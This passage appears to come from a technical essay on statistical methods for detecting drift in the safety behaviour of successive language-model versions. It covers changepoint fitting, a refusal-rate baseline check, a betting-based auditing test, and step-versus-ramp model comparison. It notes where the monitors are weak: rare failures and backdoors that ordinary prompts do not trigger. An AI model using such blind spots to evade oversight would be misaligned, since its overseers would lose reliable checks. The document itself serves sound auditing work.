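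Romano and colleagues demonstrate the benefit on measurements from a borehole, where the signal jumps between layers of rock and drifts slightly within each layer. Standard methods that assume a constant level and independent noise reported far too many changes, while theirs gave a sensible number of layers. But their borehole series has about 4,000 points, and a history of 12 versions has only 11 differences from which to estimate s. With 400 probes, each difference has a noise standard deviation of 1.8 points, much larger than a typical drift of 0.4. The analyst would have to take s from a longer history or try several values.

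This model also doesn't fit directly into the cross-fitting procedure, because the level carries over from one segment to the next and the total is no longer a sum of separately fitted losses. Romano and colleagues still find the exact minimum by dynamic programming, but their algorithm has to store the lowest total for every possible current level instead of a single number.

### Auditing against a fixed baseline

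Comparing only consecutive versions can miss drift indefinitely, because each step is small. Comparing each version with a fixed baseline measures the accumulated change. In the ramp, version 12 differs from version 11 by 0.36 points but from version 1 by 4 points.

SafeAnchor includes a simple check of this kind. After each round of training, it measures the refusal rate on 200 held-out harmful prompts and starts corrective training if the rate is more than 5% below that of the original model. The check covers only refusals. The combined safety score still fell by 11% over the five subjects, because it also depends on truthfulness and bias. The check also ignores chance variation. At a refusal rate of 90%, the difference between two independent measurements of an unchanged model has a standard deviation of about 3 points, so each new version would have about a 7% chance of a false alarm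 from a fall of more than 4.5 points.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, control false alarms however often the analyst looks. Their test compares the current model with a baseline and allows a tolerance ε:

1. Both models answer the same prompt, and a scoring function gives the answers scores b and b′ between 0 and 1.
2. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier prompts, transforms the scores so as to separate the two models. Its output always stays between −½ and ½.
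3. The test multiplies a running bet, which starts at 1, by (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′))/e^ε.
4. It reports a change if the bet ever reaches 20.

The test measures the distance between the two models as the largest average difference φ(b) − φ(b′) that any allowed network could achieve. If that distance is at most ε, the average multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1. The bet then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

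Richter and colleagues first tested for changes in toxicity with the tolerance set to zero. They removed the safety training from three models in stages and compared the resulting checkpoints with the originals. For Llama 3, the test detected even the least altered checkpoints in almost 80% of trials with up to 2,000 answers. The false alarm rate stayed below 5% for all three models.

Richter and colleagues then set a tolerance of 0.0038, the distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings. The test still detected all five versions of the model that they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks. It detected them less often as the tolerance approached the true distance. They caution that the test can miss isolated changes such as backdoors, which ordinary prompts do not trigger.

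Dividing by e^ε makes the test weak for rare failures. Suppose the baseline fails 5% of the time and the current version 9%, and their failures are independent. The best φ then adds about 0.006 per prompt to the logarithm of the bet, while a tolerance of 0.02 subtracts 0.02. The bet shrinks, so the test will rarely report that the shift exceeds the 2-point tolerance. Richter and colleagues prove that their test eventually detects every shift beyond the tolerance only if the logarithm grows on average, which it does not do here.

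A bet like the one that Li uses for graders suits failure rates better. With 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, the analyst multiplies the bet by

1 + λ × (current result − baseline result − 0.02).

If the true difference is at most 2 points, the average multiplier is at most 1, so the same guarantee holds. With failure rates of 5% and 9% and λ set to 0.15, the bet takes about 1,900 pairs of answers on average to reach 20. The analyst can carry one bet across successive versions, and the total chance of a false alarm stays at or below 5% as long as every version is within the tolerance.

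The audit gives no date for the decline. It shows only that the versions tested so far have not all stayed within the tolerance.

### Choosing between a step and a ramp

An analyst could fit both a step and a straight line and keep the one with the lower held-out loss. The two are hard to tell apart this way because each also fits the other's pattern well. The best step achieves 76% of the line's improvement over a constant rate on the even ramp, and the best line achieves 73% of the step's improvement on the jump after version 7.

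With 400 probes and a true jump, the step therefore beats the line by only 8 of its 30.2 noise units. Leaving aside errors in the fitted rates, if one of two models is exactly right and they differ by D noise units, the difference in their losses has a mean of D and a standard deviation of 2√D. For a D of 8, the difference is 8 ± 5.7, or 1.4 standard errors. With 1,600 probes and a true ramp, the line beats the step by 11.4 ± 6.8, or 1.7 standard errors. Neither difference would be statistically significant.

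The usual error bars for such a comparison can also be too narrow. According to Fava (2026), *Cross-Fitting Under Nonregularity*, this problem arises when two fitted models predict almost equally well, so that their losses differ mainly because of chance errors in the fits. Since cross-fitting uses every result for both training and testing, these errors can make the comparisons in different folds correlated. Analysts normally treat the folds as independent. If there are two folds with correlation ρ, the true variance is 1 + ρ times the variance calculated under that assumption. With a ρ of 0.5, a nominal 95% interval would cover the true difference only 89% of the time. The correlation was positive in Fava's simulations.

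For a step and a line, this is a danger mainly when the change is small compared with the noise, because both fitted models are then nearly flat. Fava's correction estimates the correlation by resampling. It requires that changing one training result has little effect on predictions for dissimilar cases, which is natural for methods such as random forests. A single failure rate or a straight line may not meet this condition, because changing one result shifts the predictions for a whole segment.

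The analyst can avoid the problem by fitting both models to one set of probes and comparing them once on the probes set aside for testing. The ordinary standard error is then valid if the probes are independent, though the comparison uses less data.

A more sensitive check is to keep the reported cut and test whether the failure rate still rises within the segments on either side of it. If there was one jump and the cut is in the right place, the expected slope is zero. On the ramp with 1,600 probes, a common slope in the two halves would be 3.4 standard errors from zero, twice as strong as the evidence from comparing losses. If the test finds a slope or is inconclusive, the analyst can still report how much the failure rate rose between the first and last versions without attributing the rise to any one update.
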